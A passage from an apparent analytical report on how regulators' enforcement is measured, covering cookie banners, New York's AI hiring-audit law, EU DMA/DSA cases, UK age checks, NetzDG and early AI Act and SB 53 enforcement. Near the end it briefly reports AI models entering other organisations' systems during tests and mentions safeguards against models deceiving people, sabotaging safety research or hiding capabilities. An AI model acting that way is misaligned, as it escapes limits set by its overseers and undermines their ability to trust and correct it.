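| Country | Cookie cases | Fines in those cases | Sites with a reject option, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | none recorded | 61% |
| Austria | 19 | none recorded | 44% |
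| Spain | 74 | €37 million | 43% |
| Slovakia | none recorded | none recorded | 43% |
| France | 43 | €645 million | 42% |
| Poland | 2 | €40,000 | 20% |
| Lithuania | none recorded | none recorded | 14% |

Denmark has the best cookie banners, although its authority cannot issue fines. Slovakia does as well as Spain and France but has no recorded cases. Across 23 countries, the correlation between the number of cases and the share of sites with a reject option was 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The correlation with published guidance was higher, at 0.62, although guidance apparently had no effect in France at the time. Authorities in countries that already care about privacy may simply be more likely to publish guidance.

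The database is noisy. It lists €225 million in cookie fines for Ireland, which looks like the WhatsApp fine. That case was about what the company told people, and it was probably included because the researchers searched case summaries for the word "cookie".

Some of the improvement came from letters sent by noyb rather than by a regulator. In May 2021 noyb threatened formal complaints against more than 500 sites that used banners from OneTrust, a large supplier. By August, according to Dimova and colleagues, 42% of the sites had fixed their problems. But noyb still filed 422 complaints, so many of the repairs must have been partial. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Official counts leave out sites that fully repaired their banners after the letter.

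Website owners have meanwhile spent more on compliance products, and the share of sites using a specialist supplier's banner rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024. In 2024, 55% of banners from Cookiebot, the most widely used supplier, had a reject option, compared with 27% of the banners that sites built themselves. The product may help, but Cookiebot lets customers leave the option out, and nearly half of those in the sample did. Buying a well-known banner is close to what Edelman called a symbolic structure, since it signals care about the law whether or not visitors can refuse.

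### A missing notice in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7.

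American regulators have long treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies by publishing the number. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers to test compliance with the law. In October and November 2023, they searched for the required documents from 391 employers, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything, which produced two more audit reports.

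In total they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Yet the researchers could not classify any of the other employers as violators, because the law covers a tool only if the employer gives it enough weight. The tool's score must be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a human judgement. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself which case it is in. Wright and colleagues list seven situations that look the same to a searcher who finds nothing:

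| The employer | Has it broken the law? |
|---|---|
| uses no automated tool | No |
| uses a covered tool and doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| uses a tool and has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Depends on whether it is right |
| accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| has paid for an audit and decided not to publish it | Yes |
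| tells candidates about the tool by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| has put the documents where searchers can't find them | Possibly, because the summary must be conspicuous |

They call this null compliance, meaning that the public can confirm that some employers comply but can't establish that any employer doesn't. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York, 14 had published an audit. The compliance rate was 100% if only those 14 used a covered tool, but 10% if 140 did. Asking employers didn't help much, because only 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

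Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Publishing a low ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the penalty for not publishing, at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The published audits are consistent with this incentive, with nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people who carry out such audits told the researchers' colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 and taken it down before the study began. Employers whose documents are easiest to find may therefore have better results than the rest.

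A missing notice can be a sign that the law changed an employer's behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes other employers in the city that gave up the tools although nobody was enforcing the law. A count of notices does not distinguish these employers from ones that ignore the law, and a count of fines includes neither group.

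### The same 32 companies, checked twice

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review in December 2025 of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years. The DCWP had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results.

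The department's count would suggest a violation rate of about 3%, while the auditors' count could mean a rate of up to 53% if each problem belonged to a different company. The auditors' 17 problems are only potential violations, and the department has not agreed to investigate all of them. Still, both sides read the same documents, and a gap this large comes from how hard each side looked. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

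Both figures leave out the employers of most interest, those that used a covered tool and published nothing. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Every company in the sample had therefore done at least part of what the law requires. Neither the department nor the Comptroller measured how many employers had used a covered tool without publishing anything.

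The department relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. In testimony on Introduction 1066, a bill for a city task force on AI and the civil service, DCWP officials said they had not received a significant number of complaints about the law, and described their approach as "education-first". The auditors phoned the city's public helpline, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Staff sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place, and told one caller to complain to the employer, so few complaints would have reached the department even if violations had been common. Candidates also can't complain unless they know that a tool rejected them, and employers that ignore the law don't tell them.

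The department told the auditors it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources kept it to a mostly complaint-driven approach. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and closer reviews of bias audits. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without them, the two steps that would have done most to show whether its low count meant anything. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it could do so and rarely did.

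The violation count may soon rise. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described "enforcement gaps" under the law. By November the department had a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. If the department reports 50 violations in 2027, the most likely explanation will be that it has started looking for them, and employers' conduct may well have improved over the same period.

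### What data protection staff say about fines

An audit shows what a company does but not why. Compliance staff know more about the reasons. In January 2024, noyb published a survey of more than 1,000 data protection professionals. Many were data protection officers, whom the GDPR requires some organisations to appoint to advise on the law and monitor compliance. Of those who answered, 63.5% said that fear of fines pushed their companies towards compliance, and 51.6% said that fines on other companies did so. The second figure is relevant to general deterrence, which official statistics cannot show.

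The 65 questions also covered pressure inside companies, including the resistance officers meet when they try to implement the law. noyb reports that 74% of respondents thought an authority would find relevant violations at an average company, and calls the data "reliable and objective".

noyb's survey may overstate how many data protection professionals believe that fear of fines influences their companies. noyb campaigns for more fines and has used the survey to argue that they are the most effective way to make companies comply. Participation was voluntary, and people who share a campaign group's views are more likely to fill in its questionnaire. If only half of all data protection professionals held this belief, the survey would still show 63.5% if believers were just 1.7 times as likely to respond as the others. If the true share were 40%, they would have to be 2.6 times as likely,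 which is harder to believe.

Respondents' own interests may also bias their answers. A data protection officer competes for money and attention with departments that earn revenue, and a board that fears the regulator is more likely to listen, so officers may sincerely overestimate the effect of enforcement. They may also underestimate it if managers act on a fine elsewhere without telling them. When asked about violations at their own employer, officers probably understate them, because few people like to report that their own work has failed. noyb avoided some of this bias by asking about an average company, but its respondents know other companies much less well than their own.

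In Telle's Norwegian lottery, the gap between the inspected importers and those that audited themselves implies that self-reports missed at least four in every nine firms with violations. An anonymous survey might miss fewer, because those importers were answering an authority that could punish them.

Surveys not run by a campaign group avoid noyb's problem with who chooses to respond, but they still record only opinions. In the 2008 survey that Johnson and colleagues used, staff opinions of a regulator poorly predicted what websites did ten years later, though this may be entirely because the answers were old.

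### Why staff and audits can both be right

Most of noyb's respondents say that fines influence their companies, yet auditors keep finding that most cookie banners don't comply. Both findings can be true, because a company can respond to fines without ending up compliant. On French sites, the reject option spread after the fines on Google and Meta, but by 2024 only 34 of the 81 sites had one. An officer at one of those 34 could truthfully say that the fines had worked, even though an audit would find that most sites had no reject option. noyb's respondents seem to have held both views, since most of them thought that fines mattered and that the average company was breaking the law.

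The survey and the audits also cover different companies. The survey's respondents work in data protection, so their employers have chosen to pay for that role. The archive study sampled websites by country and popularity, so it includes many whose owners may never have read a decision by their national authority or changed anything in response.

Fear of fines may also be too general to change a particular practice. A company can worry about the GDPR, hire an officer, rewrite its privacy policy and still keep a cookie banner without a reject button, because the button would reduce its advertising revenue and it knows of no company fined for leaving it out. The French fines removed the second reason. Companies in New York still had a similar reason not to change when the Comptroller's auditors did their work, because the department had found one problem in two years.

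To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to survey and audit the same companies, and the staff would have to answer before they knew the audit's result. Telle's lottery came close to this. Such a test would be easy to run for cookie banners, since a program can check a respondent's website in under a minute.

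## Case records from platform regulation

Regulators announce most of their formal steps against large platforms, and platforms announce many of the changes they make to their terms and products. Putting both on one timeline is the simplest way to judge whether a regulator changed a particular product. Four questions help:

- Did the change come after the step? A fine can't explain a change that came before it, but an earlier step might, so the timeline needs requests for information, preliminary findings and deadlines as well as fines.
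- Did the change match what the regulator demanded? Platforms alter their products constantly, and some alterations will follow a decision by chance. Chance is a poor explanation when the company alters the exact fee or button that the regulator objected to.
- Did the company make the change only where the rule applies? If so, its customers elsewhere give a rough idea of Y₀, what it would have done without the rule. A worldwide change is harder to interpret, because the company may have wanted it anyway or may have found one version cheaper to run than two.
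- Is there another likely cause, such as a lawsuit, a scandal or a competitor's move?

Good answers to all four questions make a strong case about one product, but they can't show how often enforcement works, because regulators choose whom to pursue.

### Apple's terms for app developers

On 23 April 2025 the Commission issued its first DMA fines, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple had restricted developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store and sending them there. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers must be able to do both free of charge. The Commission ordered Apple to remove the restrictions. The full ruling gave it 30 days before daily penalties could begin, according to the Apple news site 9to5Mac. Those penalties could have exceeded €50 million a day, a tenth of the fine.

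In June 2025 Apple published new terms for the EU. It said that the Commission was "requiring Apple to make a series of additional changes" and that Apple would appeal (Fortune, 2025). The Commission and Apple then negotiated for more than a year. In April 2026 the Coalition for App Fairness, which lobbies for app developers, still accused Apple in its *DMA Health Check* (2026) of "deliberate defiance" of the order.

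Apple (2026) announced another set of terms on 18 August 2026, to take effect on 1 October and apply equally to every developer who distributes apps in the EU. The Star's *EU 'welcomes' Apple steps to comply with digital rules* (2026) reports that the terms also lower and simplify Apple's fees and give developers more freedom to direct customers elsewhere. The Commission said it was not considering daily penalties "at this stage" and would monitor the new terms. Apple's appeal against the fine is still open.

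Apple's change followed the order, addressed the practice the order targeted, and applied only in the EU, apart from a provision that lets EU users keep using other app stores when they travel. Apple complains that it has to make such changes under threat of large fines. This complaint fits the rest of the record, although companies have reasons to exaggerate how much a regulator forces on them. It is hard to see why Apple would otherwise have cut its fees in one region.

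The threat of daily penalties probably influenced Apple more than the €500 million fine, which Apple had already incurred when it made both sets of changes. The Commission never imposed a daily penalty, so counts of fines don't include the threat. The statistics show a €500 million fine for Apple's steering case in 2025 and nothing in 2026, when Apple agreed to the terms that the Commission welcomed.

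### Meta's third option

Meta's fine concerned its requirement, from November 2023, that Facebook and Instagram users in the EU either pay for a subscription or accept personalised advertising. The dates below come mainly from the trade publication The Current.

| Date | The Commission | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | | Introduces the choice between paying and accepting |
| June 2024 | Issues preliminary findings against the "binary choice" | |
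| November 2024 | | Adds an option with less personalised ads and cuts the subscription price |
| April 2025 | Fines Meta €200 million for the original version | |
| July 2025 | Warns Meta that its service still needs changes | Asks the EU's General Court to annul the fine |
| December 2025 | Welcomes Meta's undertaking | Promises a clearer choice |
| January 2026 | | Begins to offer the new choice |

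Meta added its third option five months after the preliminary findings and five months before the fine. The fine therefore can't have caused the change, though the prospect of one may have. The option directly answered the Commission's objection, and Meta did not include it in its British scheme, which the DMA doesn't cover. This is good evidence that Meta added the option because of the DMA.

The value of the option is less clear. *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, points out that the 2024 version showed the option late in a series of screens and described it in unclear language. BEUC considers the changes that Meta made after the fine, under threat of daily penalties, to be minor. The European Commission also seems to have had a low opinion of the 2024 version, since its *Meta commits to give EU users choice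 on personalised ads* (2025) describes the January 2026 screens as the first time that Meta's social networks offered such a choice.

The Commission plans to monitor how many people use the new option. The share of users who choose it would be a better measure than the wording of the screens, because usually very few people choose an option that the design hides.

### X and Grok

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives three reasons: X sold its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, its public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough, and it failed to give researchers access to public data.

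X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to deal with the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Those deadlines passed around March and April 2026. Anyone can check whether X still sells the checkmark without verifying identity and whether its advertising archive works. Researchers can test data access by applying for data and recording what happens. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (October 2026), a paper on platforms' moderation decisions, still described researchers' access to platform data under the DSA as unreliable.

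Within weeks of the fine, people were using Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and of children. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before deploying its features in the EU. It used the DSA because it could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

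In mid-January, before the investigation began, X had announced limits on Grok's editing of images of real people. Journalists, campaigners and several governments were already pressing the company by then, so the timing doesn't show that the Commission caused the change. The €120 million fine was for breaches of transparency duties, so it was unlikely to deter the conduct under investigation. The episode is still some evidence against the idea that a first large fine makes a company more careful about all its duties.

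### Commitments without a fine

The DSA allows a company to offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of fining it. TikTok was the first to end a case this way. In April 2024 it launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand, and it threatened to suspend the rewards. Two days later TikTok suspended them itself. On 5 August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch an equivalent.

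The case took 105 days, compared with two years for X's fine and almost three for a decision in the WhatsApp inquiry. The change came straight after the threat, was exactly what the Commission wanted and applied to the EU. A total of DSA fines would not count this case. However, TikTok was giving up a new feature in two countries, while Apple was defending fees it had charged for years, so the speed of this case may be weak evidence of what commitments can achieve when a company has more to lose.

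Regulators use cases like this to argue that dialogue changes conduct before any fine appears in the statistics. The Commission used the phrase "close dialogue" about both Meta's undertaking and Apple's new terms. SCL's *European Commission issues Apple with fine under Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that on the day the Commission fined Apple, it also closed a separate investigation into whether iPhone users could easily uninstall apps, change default settings and choose a browser. Apple had made those choices easier during that investigation, which ended without a fine.

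The argument's weak point is that a regulator can also move towards the company. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability*, a legal commentary on the Apple compromise, does not object to negotiation in principle. But it notes that the fees in Apple's earlier terms went far beyond what the DMA allows, that the Commission never penalised Apple for the months of non-compliance, and that Apple used the negotiation to rework its terms for other app stores as well. Outsiders should therefore compare the final terms with the text of the law, because a comparison with the company's previous offer will nearly always show progress.

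Apple called the 2025 ruling bad for innovation, competition, its products and its users, and it went to court to argue that the DMA's stricter rules should not apply to its iPhone operating system and App Store. The court dismissed that case in July 2026, but Apple's appeal against the fine could still establish that the Commission asked for too much. A timeline can show that the DMA changed Apple's terms, but not whether Apple is right about its users. Finding out whether anyone is better off would require measuring app prices, fraud and security problems under the old and new terms.

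### Age checks in Britain

Since 25 July 2025 the UK's Online Safety Act has required pornographic sites to use "highly effective" checks to keep children out. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) records that in January 2025 the communications regulator wrote to hundreds of providers, which together ran thousands of sites, to prepare them for this. Within days of the deadline, Ofcom began investigating the providers of dozens of sites, which it chose by number of users.

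Four of the resulting fines show how differently providers responded:

| Provider | Fine over age checks | Fine over information requests | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVS Group, 18 sites | £1 million | £50,000 | No robust checks |
| Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 | £30,000 | Violation ended on 29 December 2025 |
| 8579 LLC | £1.35 million | £50,000 | Had to add checks immediately after the fine |
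| Youngtek Solutions, four sites | £500,000 | £100,000 | Violation ended on 22 September 2025 |

Kick's record is the most informative. Kick ignored the legal deadline for five months, so the law alone had not been enough. It then introduced a method that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective, which the news site DIGIT describes as a response to Ofcom's enforcement. Ofcom announced the fine more than six weeks later, on 12 February 2026. The investigation may have persuaded Kick, which would be specific deterrence, or the £1 million fine on AVS Group in early December may have, which would be general deterrence. The dates fit both explanations.

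Youngtek stopped violating the rule more than two months before the AVS fine, so that fine can't have caused the change. Ofcom still fined Youngtek £600,000, according to Digital Watch's *UK's Ofcom fines adult website over missing age checks*.

The four companies' fines total £3.88 million, less than a hundredth of Apple's. All four also failed to answer Ofcom's requests for information properly, which suggests that fines mostly fall on the providers least willing to deal with a regulator. The fines don't show what happened at the thousands of other sites, where most of the law's effect would be. A tester with a British internet connection could find out by visiting a random sample of them.

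A visit would not always be enough, because a site can have an age check that children easily get past. In July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Bit Hive, the provider of another large site, over concerns that one of its age-check methods may not be highly effective. Proving that a check is ineffective takes more effort than proving that it is missing, so Ofcom may issue fewer fines as sites move from having no checks to having poor ones.

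### Hate speech after Germany's removal law

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) gave social networks with more than two million users in the country 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts after a complaint. Penalties of up to €50 million applied from January 2018. By September 2021 only one fine was final. Facebook paid €5 million for errors in its compliance report, not for leaving posts online.

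Economists have nevertheless found effects on what people posted. In *Combating Online Hate Speech*, Andres and Slivko (2021) compared Twitter users who followed the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) with followers of a similar Austrian party. Both groups write in German, but the law applied only in Germany. They collected about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion from mid-2016 to mid-2019 and used Google's software to score how hateful each was, from 0 to 100.

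The average toxicity score fell from 45.4 to 42.0 in the German group and rose from 40.3 to 42.8 in the comparison group, a difference-in-differences of −5.9. Comparing each user with their own earlier tweets and adjusting for timing reduced the estimated effect to about −2.2, or 5% of the average. Much of the raw gap therefore came from changes in who was tweeting. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, and a test with a false start date one year earlier found no effect. Scores for threats didn't change significantly.

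Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared more hateful users in Germany with other users there. Tweets about refugees became 19% less toxic among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before the law, and about 5% less toxic among AfD followers. The 5% estimate is more believable. The most toxic quarter was chosen using tweets posted up to the start of the law, so it will have included some users partly because they were going through an unusually angry period. Their tweets would have become less toxic around that time even without the law. AfD followers weren't selected this way, and the estimate for them agrees with the Austrian comparison.

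Both studies use only tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them. A lower score could mean that Twitter deleted hateful posts or that people wrote milder ones, and Jiménez Durán and colleagues say they can't separate the two. Twitter said the law had not increased its deletions because its own rules already covered most illegal posts. But those rules also applied in Austria, so they can't easily explain why only German users improved.

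In interviews for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate*, organisations that work on hate speech reported little impact on how common or visible it was, and pointed out that a law triggered by complaints misses whatever nobody reports. Their impression is consistent with the statistics, because few readers would notice a fall of two points on a scale of 100.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also looked for an effect on violence. They used records of about 10,000 attacks and other incidents against refugees to compare German municipalities with many AfD followers on Facebook to those with few. Trends were similar before the law. Afterwards, incidents fell by about 1% more for each standard deviation of extra AfD followers per head. Places with many AfD voters did not see a similar fall, which suggests the cause wasn't far-right areas calming down as the refugee crisis passed. The effect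 was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, which would fit a law that made it harder to organise online. This last result is tentative because the researchers knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases.

The 1% figure is also approximate, because more than half of the municipalities had no incident in the whole period, and the researchers' scale doesn't convert reliably into percentages when so many counts are zero. As a separate check, they combined 21 other countries into a "synthetic Germany" whose hate crime rates before the law resembled Germany's. By that comparison, the law prevented roughly 250 violent hate crimes a year.

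NetzDG doesn't seem to have driven users away, which is relevant to the companies' argument that such rules harm users. Visitors to the four large platforms that the law covered rose by about 8% relative to three large sites that it didn't cover, such as Wikipedia, and relative to the same platforms abroad.

### Counting moderation decisions

The DSA has created an official statistic about the conduct of companies rather than the regulator. Whenever a platform removes or restricts something, it must send a statement of its reasons to a public database that the Commission runs. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that failing to do so can itself count as a violation. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025 alone.

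The same platforms must also publish summary reports, and since July 2025 they have had to use the Commission's standard templates. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, the numbers should match:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
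| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Platform rankings based on the database can be badly wrong. TikTok submitted about 280 times as many statements per user as X, which makes X look as if it hardly moderates. According to the platforms' own reports, TikTok took only about 4.5 times as many of the corresponding moderation actions per user. Most of the apparent difference arises because X sends the database only its decisions on illegal content.

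Statements can also list more actions than a platform's own report. Snapchat's statements include 1.76 million actions that followed users' complaints about illegal content, but its report has 2,961. X submitted no statements on 52 days, and half of those it did submit arrived a month or more after the decision. In nearly all of them, X claims to have handled AI-generated or manipulated media without automation on the day it was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

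They can't tell which source is right when the two disagree, and they would miss any action that a platform left out of both. Their data also cover only the first six months of the new templates, so reporting may improve, though the problems are not new. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit, found that only three of 16 very large platforms filled in the optional field for the content's language. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) argues that the structure of the reporting tools lets platforms meet the formal requirement with minimal or vague entries. Platforms that do this comply only symbolically, because the rule is meant to inform the public.

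Even perfect entries would be hard to interpret. Pinterest's statements per user rose from about 0.5 in the database's early data to two in late 2025, which could mean more harmful content, stricter moderation or a new way of counting. The database is more useful for finding discrepancies. A regulator that sees 0.17 million YouTube actions in one record and 30 million in another can send YouTube a request for information asking it to explain the difference.

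## What regulators of advanced AI have done so far

The European Commission's first formal step under the AI Act was also to send requests for information, on 24 August 2026. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI that November. By early December neither had announced a penalty under its new AI law.

### Europe's year of dialogue

The AI Office held technical compliance dialogues between August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began, and August 2026, when it could enforce them. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as a way to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers also signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can follow to meet their duties.

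The Commission's account gives neither the number of dialogues nor an example of a change a provider made because of them. Outsiders can count the signatures, but signing is a promise, and some signatories may already have been following the code's practices. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the Office's approach that year very cooperative. He saw it from the providers' side, as the founder of a firm that represents them in the EU.

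Before its formal powers began, the Commission said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the dialogues would continue. Once the powers began, though, the Office could act if the dialogues failed. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also announced a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. The Office treats what it receives as confidential, so outsiders will probably see the number of complaints at most. The whistleblower tool is likely to matter more than the complaint tool, because the public sees even less of how a developer tests a model before release than New York's job applicants see of hiring tools.

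### What "more than 30 requests" counts

The Commission titled its first requests "Simple request for information". Two days after they went out, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, who described two sets of questions.

The Commission sent some developers of the most advanced models questions about safety and security. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies, separately, how they comply with the EU's copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

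In the weeks before, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. On 1 September, AFP ran a story on the requests, which Boursorama carried as *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), a headline that linked them to the incidents. On Euractiv's account, the figure of more than 30 comes from the copyright questions, so the headline could easily mislead readers into thinking that the EU was questioning dozens of companies about escaped AI agents. In October Virkkunen named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

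The figure is closer to a count of companies that had not answered informal questions than to a count of dangerous ones. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in very close contact with them for months. The figure also isn't a count of violations, because older models still have until August 2027 to comply. If it falls next year, companies may have become more cooperative, or the Office may have asked fewer questions.

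Companies must by law answer a formal request, but according to Euractiv a company risks a fine for not answering only if it also fails to answer a second request. The first request therefore puts little pressure on a company that wants to delay. The replies will contain the most useful evidence, but the Commission has rarely published such material under the DSA.

### Thirty-six people

The unit that uses the new powers has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission had 295 at the end of 2025, but it also handles thousands of complaints and data breaches a year. If the EU unit only supervised 15 providers of the most capable models, it would have more than two people for each, a much higher ratio than at most data protection authorities. If it also had to process copyright answers from 30 other companies,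 it would have less than one person per company.

The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. But few people have the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and 36 people can't monitor every developer's test environment.

Regulators did not discover the most serious incident of the summer, an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts can be true if the notification came after the blog post or did not reach Parliament.

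National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single contact point for the Act. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so this delay doesn't weaken them. National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems, including the rules on labelling deepfakes and on telling people that software is reading their emotions.

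Any future total of AI Act fines will mix very different cases. A shop fined for analysing its customers' faces without putting up a notice and a developer fined for failing to protect its most capable model from theft would each add one to the count. If small national fines are as numerous as they are under the GDPR, most of the fines counted will be for cases like the shop's. The EU has also postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so the total may jump in those years simply because more rules apply.

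### Four months without a fine

The Commission took two years to fine X under the DSA. An AI Act case that began on 2 August 2026 and took as long would end in August 2028, so the lack of fines by December 2026 is to be expected whether the regulator is strict or passive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks the AI Office is equally likely to be active or passive. An active office would have a 2% chance of fining somebody within four months, and a passive one would have no chance. After four months without a fine, the observer should lower the probability that the office is active only slightly, from 50% to 49.5%. If an active office would have a 60% chance of imposing a fine within two years, two years without one should lower the probability to about 29%.

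Even in 2028, a total of zero fines would be evidence only about the regulator, not about developers' behaviour. TikTok withdrew its rewards programme without paying a fine, and a similar success by the AI Office would leave the total at zero.

### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About six weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, in case a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had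 released the model without these safeguards and so broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

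To count this as a violation, someone would first have to decide what the framework OpenAI wrote meant. The law required OpenAI to publish and justify the change if the safety report materially changed the framework, but required nothing if the report only explained the existing text. They would also have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

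The problem Edelman described is sharper here because a frontier developer writes the rule, interprets it, and runs the test that determines whether it applies. A developer that wants to avoid violations has an incentive to write loose rules.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By December it had not announced an SB 53 case over the release. An outsider can't tell whether the office looked into the complaint and found nothing, is still investigating, or never started.

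The complaint came from outside the government, as critics of SB 53 had predicted. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

### An attack that nobody had to report

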